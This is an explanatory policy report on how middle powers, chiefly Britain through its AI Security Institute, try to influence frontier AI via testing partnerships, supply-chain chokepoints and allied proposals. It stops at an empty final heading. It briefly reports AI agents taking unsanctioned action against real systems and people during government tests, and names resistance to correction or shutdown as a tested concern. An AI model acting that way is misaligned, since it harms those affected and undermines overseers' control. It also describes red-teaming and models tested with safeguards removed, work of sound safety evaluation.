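# How Middle Powers Use Technical Partnerships with Allies to Influence Frontier AI

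## Frontier AI, middle powers and safety institutes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. American and Chinese companies build most of them. Nearly every other country depends on foreign models, and would also suffer if one helped a terrorist or broke into a power grid.

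Since 2023 some of those countries, Britain above all, have tried to gain influence by being useful. They run government laboratories that test new models, and they offer the United States testing methods, skilled staff and intelligence in return for early access to models. A technical partnership is an agreement of this sort, under which governments share methods, results, staff or access to models. Observers disagree about whether these partnerships give the smaller country any real say over what companies build and release.

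### Why other governments want to see inside

A model acquires its abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. An official who examines one chatbot or coding assistant sees only some of what the underlying model can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) lists the abilities that cause most concern: real help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Some of these abilities have already appeared in testing. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, reported that AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, had taken unsanctioned action against real computer systems and people during its tests. It counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

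Governments also want the models for their own defence, because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, attacker or defender. Two British pilot projects had helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems by October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

The obstacle is that firms with headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law, make most of the strongest models, as members of parliament point out in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, so a government laboratory can examine them without permission, though by then it is too late to ask for changes before release. The AI Security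 Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well at hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier; through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Because closed models stay on their developers' servers, the struggle over access concerns them, and the leading ones are American.

### What counts as a middle power

Scholars of diplomacy have used the term "middle power" for decades without agreeing on a definition. They have classified countries by economic and military strength, regional influence, conduct in bodies such as the United Nations, and whether a government calls its country a middle power. Canada and Australia are the usual examples. Britain is a poor fit because it has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

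Writers on AI use "middle power" more narrowly. For the policy analyst Anton Leicht, it means the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues thought this definition too closely tied to wealth. It leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, whose governments are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, as well as Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They instead define an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy. Such a country hosts no frontier developer and cannot regulate the creation of models, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy them and what those companies must demonstrate.

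One test of which countries host a frontier developer uses the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, and both companies train their own models, but outside estimates put neither above the threshold. A fixed threshold is a fragile test because training runs keep growing. A French company could pass 10²⁶ operations and still be far behind the leaders, and France's bargaining position would hardly have changed. Britain is hard to classify for a different reason. Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.

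These cases fit better under a looser definition, in which a middle power is a country with real diplomatic, technical or economic weight that is neither the United States nor China and does not lead in building frontier AI. Britain, France, Canada and Japan all qualify. According to Schwab and colleagues, each faces the problem of governing models made elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". Leicht gives a bleaker description, in which countries without a frontier developer at home absorb AI's disruption and capture few of its gains.

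### The British and American institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain's began in April 2023 as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general models that companies use to make many products. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, recounts that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained promises of early access to models from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. The two institutes signed a memorandum on joint testing in April 2024. At a summit in Seoul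 the next month, governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November.

Both institutes have since changed their names, and the changes partly reflect what politicians want from them. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. He focused it on risks "with security implications", such as the use of AI in cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse and the making of chemical and biological weapons, and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit. Kore and Dhawan link the change to a hardening American attitude. Four months later the American body also dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

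On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). By early November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its job has not changed. NIST's own description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, calls it industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Its agreements with developers use the older initials, CAISI.

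Britain spends more on its institute than the United States does, despite being the smaller power. CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million a year. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

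A partnership looks plausible at all because Britain, which lacks the models, has better-funded public testers than the United States. This comparison somewhat overstates Britain's advantage, because parts of the American government besides CAISI review models.

### How a model reaches a government tester

Pre-deployment testing, in which a model is tested before its developer releases it, starts with a voluntary agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 with the American institute, now called CAISI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Britain's arrangements grew out of the promises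 Sunak obtained in 2023, and UK AISI has added research memoranda with individual companies, including Google DeepMind.

The developer then supplies a version of the model, which may differ from the one the public will get. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records that, under the American agreements of May 2026, companies may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A public model should refuse a request for help with a nerve agent, so testing it shows how well the refusals work but little about what the model knows. That knowledge becomes the main concern if somebody later finds a way round the safeguards or steals the model.

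Kore and Dhawan describe four kinds of test. In automated assessments, software puts a model through large sets of tasks and scores the answers. In red-teaming, experts try to provoke harmful output. Human uplift studies measure how much a model's help improves people's performance on a task, which may be a dangerous one. Agent evaluations test how a model behaves when it can act with some autonomy. UK AISI wrote Inspect, software for running such tests, and made it open source. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some American ones, use it.

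Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, have argued that developers can game these tests by training on the questions, and that small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. The second problem is especially serious for pre-deployment testing, because a developer may keep adjusting a model after the government has tested it, which makes the results a less reliable guide to the version released.

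After testing a model, the institute reports its findings to the developer, which decides how to respond. UK AISI does not certify any model as safe, and its staff acknowledge that the science has no settled standards to base a certificate on. Only some findings become public. UK AISI publishes research but keeps certain details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare for the tests. CAISI has stopped publishing its results, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. Outsiders therefore sometimes cannot tell what a test found or whether the developer changed anything in response.

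No British law requires a developer to take any of these steps. UK AISI is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's safety framework. It adds that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither disclosure of incidents nor action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. A company can therefore legally decline to sign, send the model late, allow too little time, or read the findings and release the model anyway.

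CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements, and Congress has not yet established it in law. In June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill that would do so and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, only the European Union places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings.

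### Access, leverage and influence

Much of the disagreement about these partnerships comes from treating access, leverage and influence as the same thing, although a country can have any of them without the others.

Access is permission to use or test a model, especially before its release. British scientists had access in October 2026, when the government confirmed that they were evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Access can be interrupted, as it had been for 17 days earlier that autumn at the White House's request.

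Leverage is what the other side would lose if cooperation ended. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, and a developer that shut it out would lose a free and skilled team of testers. That loss would matter less if the developer could easily replace them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn of growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. If a company could quickly get the same work done elsewhere, Britain would have little leverage over it, even if AISI's testing were excellent.

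Influence means getting a developer or the leading government to act differently than it otherwise would have. For example, UK AISI influences a company if it finds a way to make a model give instructions for a weapon, the company's own staff had missed it, and the company fixes the flaw before release. If the staff had already found the flaw, or the company releases the model unchanged, the British testers had access and did good work but had no influence. Finding dozens of vulnerabilities therefore shows skill, but the count alone cannot show how many releases changed as a result. Similarly, American testers' use of Inspect, a British tool, counts as influence only if they would otherwise have tested differently or less.

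There are three main views on how a middle power can gain influence over frontier AI. The first is that it should work as closely as possible with the United States and gain influence by contributing testing skill, staff and intelligence. The second is that such contributions bring no lasting influence, and that a country should bargain with scarce assets that American developers cannot quickly replace, such as specialised chipmaking equipment. The third is that no middle power has enough influence alone, so they should pool their money, markets and expertise.

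## The case for close technical partnership with the United States

British governments of both main parties have bet on close work with American companies and the American state. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Few organisations can test a frontier model well for dangerous abilities, so a government that can do it has a scarce skill.
2. Developers want that skill because it finds flaws their own staff miss, and Washington wants it because it adds to American capacity.
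3. Companies and American officials therefore let the testers see new models early.
4. Early sight lets the smaller country warn other governments, press developers to fix flaws before release, and shape testing methods before they harden into rules.

Testing methods are still unsettled, so a country that helps develop them now can build its own concerns into them. A country that joins after Congress or a standards body has set the rules can only accept or refuse them. Partnership also gives firms a reason to cooperate that legal compulsion does not. Britain could pass a law requiring developers to hand over models, but an American firm that disliked the law could release its products in Britain late, or not at all. If the firm finds British testers useful, it has its own reasons to give them access.

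The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* similarly describes the institute's work as meant both to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers secure their systems. On this view, the institute gains that understanding in exchange for helping developers.

The April 2024 memorandum between the British and American institutes applied the same idea to governments. It provided for joint testing, shared research, shared access to models and transfers of experts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. BTW Media's *U.S. and UK announce partnership on science of AI safety* reported that the institutes planned at least one joint test and promised to seek similar partnerships with other countries.

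### What Britain brings

Britain's main contribution to the partnership is technical experts. People who can break a frontier model's safeguards can earn more at the companies that build the models, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with drawing top technical talent into government. In 2024, when its *Fourth progress report* announced an office in San Francisco, close to the American developers, AISI had just over 30 researchers. It now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

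The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That breadth is useful because a government laboratory that works with several developers can tell whether a weakness is specific to one model or common to all of them. A company's own testers know their model best, but they usually see rival models only after release.

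Britain also gives away its testing software, Inspect. Testers who adopt it take on some British choices about how to set up and score tests.

Governments also have secret knowledge that can help companies test their models. A company can check whether its model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but its staff may not know whether the explanation would work. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI credits the US government with classified intelligence and expertise in weapons defence that no company can replicate. Britain has similar assets, and its National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work with UK AISI, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But if Washington can supply this expertise, Britain's is most valuable where British agencies know something the Americans do not. Secrecy prevents outsiders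 from judging how often that happens.

Finally, Britain can offer a second opinion from outside the United States. The American government wants its companies to succeed, so other countries may doubt its word that an American model is safe. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI can act as an "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it. But analysts at the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research body, observe that Britain chose to follow American instincts on AI regulation at the expense of alignment with the European Union. That choice may have made British testers more welcome in Washington and other countries less likely to see them as neutral.

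### How early sight could become a say

The clearest example of a warning came in late November 2026, when UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On the day UK AISI published the letter, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to reach an agreement.

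Supporters of the partnership can fairly point out that most heads of government have no team of their own to tell them this from direct experience. Without early access, Burnham would have depended more on the companies' accounts of their own models. The letter informed British policy, but it is too soon to know whether it will change a decision in Washington or at a developer. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China.

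A tester who finds a flaw before release can tell the developer privately, and the developer can fix it without admitting a public failure. The British government says its findings have helped strengthen safeguards, though support for that claim depends on the record of individual tests.

Shaping standards is the slowest route and possibly the most durable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, often with British help. If those bodies test models in broadly the same way, a developer that sells worldwide has good reason to prepare for that kind of test, even where no law requires it.

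The history fits the four steps only loosely. Sunak obtained his promises of early access in 2023, before the British taskforce had hired most of its testers, so political attention secured the promises and technical skill came later. Skill may still explain why developers continued to cooperate and expanded that cooperation to include research agreements and joint work on safeguards. This claim is narrower than the third step and easier to defend.

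### Proposals to go further

Some of the strongest arguments for including allies come from Americans. A December 2024 paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, urged the United States to start "working very hard with allies" on frontier AI. It argued that, besides checking whether private products are safe, Washington must work out what its most dangerous enemies could do with frontier AI and how to counter it. An ally with good intelligence services can help more with the second task than one with only a testing laboratory. *The Case for Cooperation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also argues for closer work between British and American intelligence on AI, cloud computing and quantum computing.

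The two governments have already extended their cooperation in defence. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), published on 23 September, describes a new partnership between the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's chief AI office to develop systems that both forces can use and to protect critical infrastructure. Close military cooperation evidently did not protect UK AISI's testing arrangement, though a supporter might expect each new tie to make the others harder to cut. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, as Stan (2026) recounts in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

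In June 2026 two American research organisations published proposals for working with allies. RAND's *Advancing U.S.–UK Cooperation to Secure Frontier Artificial Intelligence* deals with Britain, and the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) deals with allies in general. *Allies and partners* proposes a system through which governments would share information about AI risks, vulnerabilities and capabilities in real time. The system would build on the network of national institutes that governments launched in Seoul in 2024, and on alliances such as the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The United States and Britain, which regularly test advanced models, would share their results with the other governments.

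Scott and Pan also propose that the United States and its allies jointly write the safety and security standards that exported AI products must meet, and that American officials promote allied technology abroad alongside their own. To ease allies' fears that Washington might one day switch off the AI systems they depend on, Scott and Pan recommend joint contingency plans and firmer assurances of continued service.

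In return, allies would align their export controls with American ones and join an American effort to counter Chinese influence. Scott and Pan also see strict data localisation laws, which require data to stay inside a country, as an obstacle to cooperation, and hope shared security measures will make governments less inclined to insist on them. These terms may be a small concession for a country like Britain, whose government already leans towards the American approach. They would be a larger one for a country that sells a lot of technology to China or is trying to rely less on American suppliers.

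The brief's main weakness is that most of the promises in it depend on Washington. It is part of the Atlantic Council's commission report *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), which aims to strengthen the American position, and it acknowledges that allies remain sceptical of American intentions. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), another RAND study, calls European wariness of dependence on the United States "neither irrational nor hostile". The plan relies on trust, so it will struggle to win over governments whose main complaint is that they cannot rely on American promises. Sharing would also need the developers' cooperation, and some might hand over less if the results went to a dozen governments.

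The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a narrower proposal that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for the risks of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, and on technical ways to verify what AI developers are doing. This work would suit Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also name verification as a field in which UK AISI could make a "big bet", and a country that does the early work there would not have to replace anyone else's methods.

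Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has proposed a much bolder partnership, in which allies would help build frontier models as well as test them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a US-led public-private partnership that would carry out frontier training runs at a few highly secure sites. His argument starts from the growing scale of training. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ computing operations to train, and Belfield thought a run 10,000 times larger possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of advanced chips, about as much electricity as a city of a million people uses, and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. Only the richest companies and states could take part, so the realistic options would be projects run by large technology companies, single nations or an alliance. He argues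 that an alliance would be more legitimate and more secure than the other two, and less likely to provoke rivals.

Belfield proposes that the governments agree on a pilot project, run it, and gradually raise their investment if it goes well. They would then bring in the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Allies would gain a place inside the project, where they could object to the plan for a model instead of only testing it after somebody else had decided to build it.

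The allies' obligations come mainly from the wider scheme to which the project belongs. Countries would regulate large training runs at home and accept monitoring by a new international agency, modelled on the one that inspects civil nuclear sites. Those without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Access to chips would therefore be a main reason to join, and a country's usefulness as a tester would matter less than it does in the bargain UK AISI represents.

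Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades, and notes that his scenarios would be much less compelling if cheaper training methods weakened the link between computing power and ability. American companies also already lead without allied governments as partners, so Washington would need a strong reason to share control of its most valuable technology. In a project led by the United States, allies might take part in decisions without being able to block them.

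### What the case depends on

Even the modest version of the partnership fails if British expertise is easy to replace. For now, UK AISI is far better funded than CAISI, and an experienced team takes years to build, but the American government could decide to spend more. By giving Inspect away, Britain spreads its methods but also makes it cheaper for others to set up a competing laboratory.

Access also has to last long enough for the investment to pay off. *Sovereign by necessity*, a 2026 study of export controls on frontier AI, concludes that Britain can buy evaluation capacity but cannot buy "continuity of access to American frontier models" on its own. The interruption of autumn 2026 showed that the White House can in practice suspend access with a request. Supporters can answer that access came back, and that Britain's nuclear partnership with the United States survived a much longer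 break. Historical evidence is needed to determine whether skill restored either one.

The last assumption is that developers and American officials act on what British testers find. If they do, a few weeks of early access could prevent serious harm without Britain having to pass a law. Otherwise, Britain will have paid to learn more about dangers it cannot reduce. Testers who want to keep their access also have some reason to soften their criticism or keep it private, because the company that receives a critical report decides whether to send its next model.

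## The case for bargaining with scarce assets

Developers and the American government could eventually replace British testers, so advocates of a second approach consider testing skill a poor bargaining asset. They want middle powers to bargain with chokepoints, the parts of the AI supply chain that few can provide and others cannot quickly replace. The usual example is the machines that print advanced chips.

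Many of these advocates also ask for less in return. They mainly want a reliable supply of American AI, and some have given up on changing how American companies build it.

### Leicht's critique of the safety movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued for this lower aim in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026). He thinks AI safety advocates wrongly believe that middle powers can affect how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models. He expects the advocates' efforts to fail, whether they promote national safety laws, lobby governments to press Washington and Beijing, look for economic threats that could force concessions, or seek signatures for a treaty.

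Leicht's main example of the legal route is the European Union's AI Act. A law about what companies may sell in Europe can change how they develop models, because few will build a separate model for one market. But he expects the EU to retreat if a rule becomes burdensome, since developers can ask the American government to step in. He also argues that such rules work best when mid-level officials settle them quietly, as perhaps happened with Europe's data protection law, and that this is no longer possible now that heads of government care about AI.

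Leicht is harsher about treaties. He sees no way that an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and he doubts that most of the people who matter have heard of the call for "red lines" at the United Nations. He credits Conjecture and ControlAI, two safety organisations, with spelling out that coercion would require middle powers to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. But he thinks such a coalition could not hold, because each member would gain by defecting.

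The attempt also has drawbacks. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety as a European import. In middle powers, advocates who ask politicians to use scarce bargaining power for the good of the world lose their attention on subjects where advocates could help. Leicht would have advocates work on defences against AI-assisted crime and attack, on economies that may lose income to American developers they cannot tax, and on national AI strategy. He argues that a government that cannot regulate the models has to pay for defences if it is convinced of the danger.

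Leicht's examples are laws, treaties and threats. His critique applies only in part to voluntary testing, which requires no legal commitment and provokes less of the backlash he describes. His point that a developer can refuse whatever it finds annoying still applies. Some safety funders remain unpersuaded by his critique. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million, through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for work that included building middle-power leverage and using it to make AI safer.

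### Importing AI on better terms

A country that can neither shape frontier models nor afford to build them has to buy them. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that second-best models will often not be enough, because a country's firms compete with firms that have the best models, and its defenders face attackers who may have them. Yet most countries import AI through subscriptions, pay-per-use access and free open models, on terms that the supplier can change.

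AI also differs from ordinary software, which costs little to supply to one more customer. Every answer from a frontier model uses computing power, so a developer short of chips has to choose whom to serve. Leicht's *Cut Off* (May 2026) concludes that a large market of willing buyers matters less than it did in earlier waves of technology. ORF Middle East, a research institute, reported that a Singaporean minister told parliament that month that the government had no direct access to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model with strong hacking abilities.

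Leicht separates the dangers by severity, because the remedies differ. In the mildest case, exporters raise prices or hold back their best version, as greedy software vendors do. A country can guard against that by keeping several suppliers and building systems that let it swap one model for another. A worse danger is rationing, in which exporters divert computing power to their own training runs or to American customers. Countries cannot stockpile AI as they do oil, so Leicht suggests buying from data centres in many places and building some at home. The worst case is a complete cut-off. No country can remove that risk cheaply, he argues, but a government can run its most sensitive systems in its own secure data centres, and allies can keep a company such as Mistral going as a joint fallback.

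He would secure the supply itself by trading data centres for access. The ally offers an American company a site and cheap power, and in return the company promises in writing to give the ally's market the same models as the American market. If the company breaks its promise, its expensive data centre loses its electricity. If Washington orders it to break the promise, the company has a financial reason to lobby against the order.

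In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Leicht estimated that an ally would need to offer roughly a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, ready in one to two years, to get such a guarantee. He knew of no agreement that already contained one. He preferred deals with companies to deals with the American government, which can reopen them over unrelated disputes. In December 2025, for instance, it brought food safety standards into talks on a British-American technology deal. Leicht limited his claim to commercial products. For models restricted to vetted users, he thought an ally would need to meet American security standards, including on ties to China, and that data centres would help only slightly.

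### An invented bargain

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why a scarce asset should get a country better terms. Suppose cooperation between a larger and a smaller partner is worth 40 in total. Without it, the larger partner would still have 34, because it can do most things alone, and the smaller would have 2. Neither will accept less than it could get alone, so they are bargaining over the remaining 4. If they split that evenly, the smaller ends with 4 and the larger with 36.

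Now suppose the smaller partner controls something the larger badly needs, so that the larger would keep only 24 after a break. That leaves 14 to split. The smaller partner ends with 9, although cooperation is worth no more than before and the smaller would be no better off alone. Its leverage comes from the larger partner's loss from a break, which has risen from 2 to 7.

| Situation | Total value | Larger has alone | Smaller has alone | Left to split | Smaller ends with | Larger's loss from a break |
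|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 34 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Smaller holds a scarce asset | 40 | 24 | 2 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Smaller adds a skill worth 2 that the larger could replace | 42 | 36 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Smaller adds a skill worth 2 that nobody can replace | 42 | 34 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Smaller builds a better fallback | 40 | 34 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The third row shows the objection to relying on testing partnerships. Testing makes cooperation more valuable, but the smaller partner gains nothing from supplying it if the larger partner could get equally good testing elsewhere. British testing could be replaced, though slowly, so it probably falls between the third and fourth rows.

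In the last row, the smaller partner invests in a fallback, as Leicht recommends doing with Mistral. Its leverage falls, but it gets a better deal because it needs the larger partner less. A country can therefore protect itself without gaining any power over Washington.

Real negotiators do not know each other's figures and need not split anything evenly. The calculation also assumes that both sides keep their word.

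### Four futures

How much a chokepoint is worth depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) describes four possible worlds, which differ in how fast the frontier advances and how much more capable the leading models are than free or cheap ones. The article calls this gap in ability the "frontier premium".

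In the scenario called Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and Chinese systems fall far behind American ones. Huge amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and developers learn to block distillation, the practice of training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Washington then has both the motive and the means to restrict access to the best models, as it briefly did in June 2026. A middle power's best protection may be a place in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off.

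The names of the other three worlds suggest where they belong. Tiered Access fits a large gap with slower progress. Washington could still ration the best models, but an excluded country would fall behind more gradually and have time to negotiate better access. Transform or Die fits fast progress with a small gap, where most countries could get powerful models and the danger would be reorganising firms and public services too slowly. Adopt for Advantage fits slow progress with a small gap, where cheap models do nearly everything and the gains go to whoever uses them well. Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own economies.

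Winter-Levy and colleagues think chokepoints help middle powers in almost every future, and help most in those where AI threatens them most. When the gap between frontier models and the alternatives is large, a country needs something to offer for models it cannot get elsewhere. When the gap is small, access to frontier models matters less, but running models across whole economies still takes chips, so a country that makes essential chip equipment can bargain with it for other things. Chokepoints probably matter least when progress is slow and cheap models are good enough.

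But a chokepoint is hard to acquire on demand. Taiwan's strength in chips goes back to investments in the early 1980s, and a country that starts now cannot be sure which part of the supply chain will matter. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht suggests that countries look more widely, for any sector that AI progress needs in order to have real-world effects. A factory that can quickly build what a model designs, and send back data on how well it worked, might qualify. He also wants governments to screen foreign takeovers, since owners may sell such assets before anyone understands their value.

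American planners value some of the same assets. Giambertoni also developed four futures, but from the American point of view and with different variables: whether profits go to general-purpose or specialised AI, and how openly developers release advanced models. Two kinds of cooperation with Europe were useful in all four. Keeping the supply of lithography machines secure supports the case for chokepoints, and joint work on testing and standards supports the case for British-style partnership. But her study measures what is useful to the United States, and the table above shows that a useful contribution brings little influence if the larger partner could replace it.

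### Dutch machines and Emirati money

The Dutch company ASML is the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes the company as a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands. In principle, the Netherlands belongs in the second row of the table.

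So far, this asset has not let the Netherlands and Japan act independently of the United States. In January 2023 both countries agreed with Washington to align their exports with American restrictions on selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, as Quah (2026) recounts in *US Economic Statecraft, Asian Economic Diplomacy*. The Netherlands thus limited ASML's market to fit American policy. Giambertoni considers the controls necessary but notes that they reduce the revenue that funds ASML's research, on which American AI hardware also depends. The agreement is only a weak test of whether a country can use lithography to gain access to AI models, since few governments were worried about access at the time. It does suggest that Washington has ways to pressure a country that controls a chokepoint.

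A Dutch threat would also be clumsy. ASML sells to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, so halting sales would hurt friendly economies as well as American AI companies, and factories could keep using the machines they already own. Leicht discusses threats over chip equipment mainly as a way to protect a joint middle-power model project. He proposes that the Europeans, Japan and South Korea offer the United States exclusive supply in return for a share of the finished chips, and threaten to limit supply or sell some equipment to China if Washington refuses.

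The United Arab Emirates has no comparable machine. It offered money, energy and a useful location, and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data centre programme. Chatham House argues that the Emirates aligned from a position of strength and won substantial concessions, including access to advanced models. Leicht thinks their bargaining position was weak. In his account, they struggled even to persuade Washington to let them import the chips and could not ask for much more.

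The two accounts differ partly because they measure different things. The Emirates got chips and data centres. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, the Trump administration also signalled support in May 2025 for training frontier-scale models in the Gulf, which it has not offered its partners generally. But the United States can find money and energy elsewhere, while the Emirates cannot find another supplier of equally good chips, so the Americans kept most of the control. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the Indian and Emirati experience that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, though they need not depend on the United States or China.

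### Making Washington keep its promises

Even a good bargain may not last, because an ally typically hands over its asset first and needs access for years afterwards. In the invented example, if the larger partner uses the years of cooperation to learn to do without the scarce asset, what it could get alone rises from 24 back to 34, and the smaller partner's share falls from 9 to 4 at the next negotiation. This could happen quickly if frontier AI itself speeds up the search for substitutes.

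A written guarantee would help, and Chatham House advises countries to set out in bilateral agreements what access they will have and when the other side may suspend it. But Lawfare reports that the White House science office has offered no guarantee of uninterrupted access to the most advanced American AI. Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the administration had not published its new framework for frontier models, so outsiders could not tell whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

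An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, makes much more drastic proposals. It recommends that middle powers support the United States against China in return for continued access to frontier AI, and be willing to take their chips and chip equipment to China if Washington refuses. To deter the United States from withdrawing access once it has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, allies would demand kill switches that let them destroy American data centres. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. Later, the United States would build its superintelligence to refuse any order to crush other countries, and perhaps to guarantee them equal access.

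These ideas address a real problem, because a promise is more credible when breaking it harms whoever made it, but it is hard to imagine an American president accepting them. A kill switch would let foreign governments, and anyone who hacked them, destroy the country's most valuable machines. The essay concedes that a binding superintelligence might require the United States to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, and that other countries would struggle to verify that it had done so.

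American commercial interest is a weaker but more realistic restraint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht co-wrote, urges Washington to make the United States the world's default AI supplier before China can compete, starting with treaty allies and important countries in the Global South. A supplier with that ambition should care about its reputation. Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) warned that the June restrictions undermined this goal. Washington imposed them anyway, and after lifting them the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

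### Retaliation

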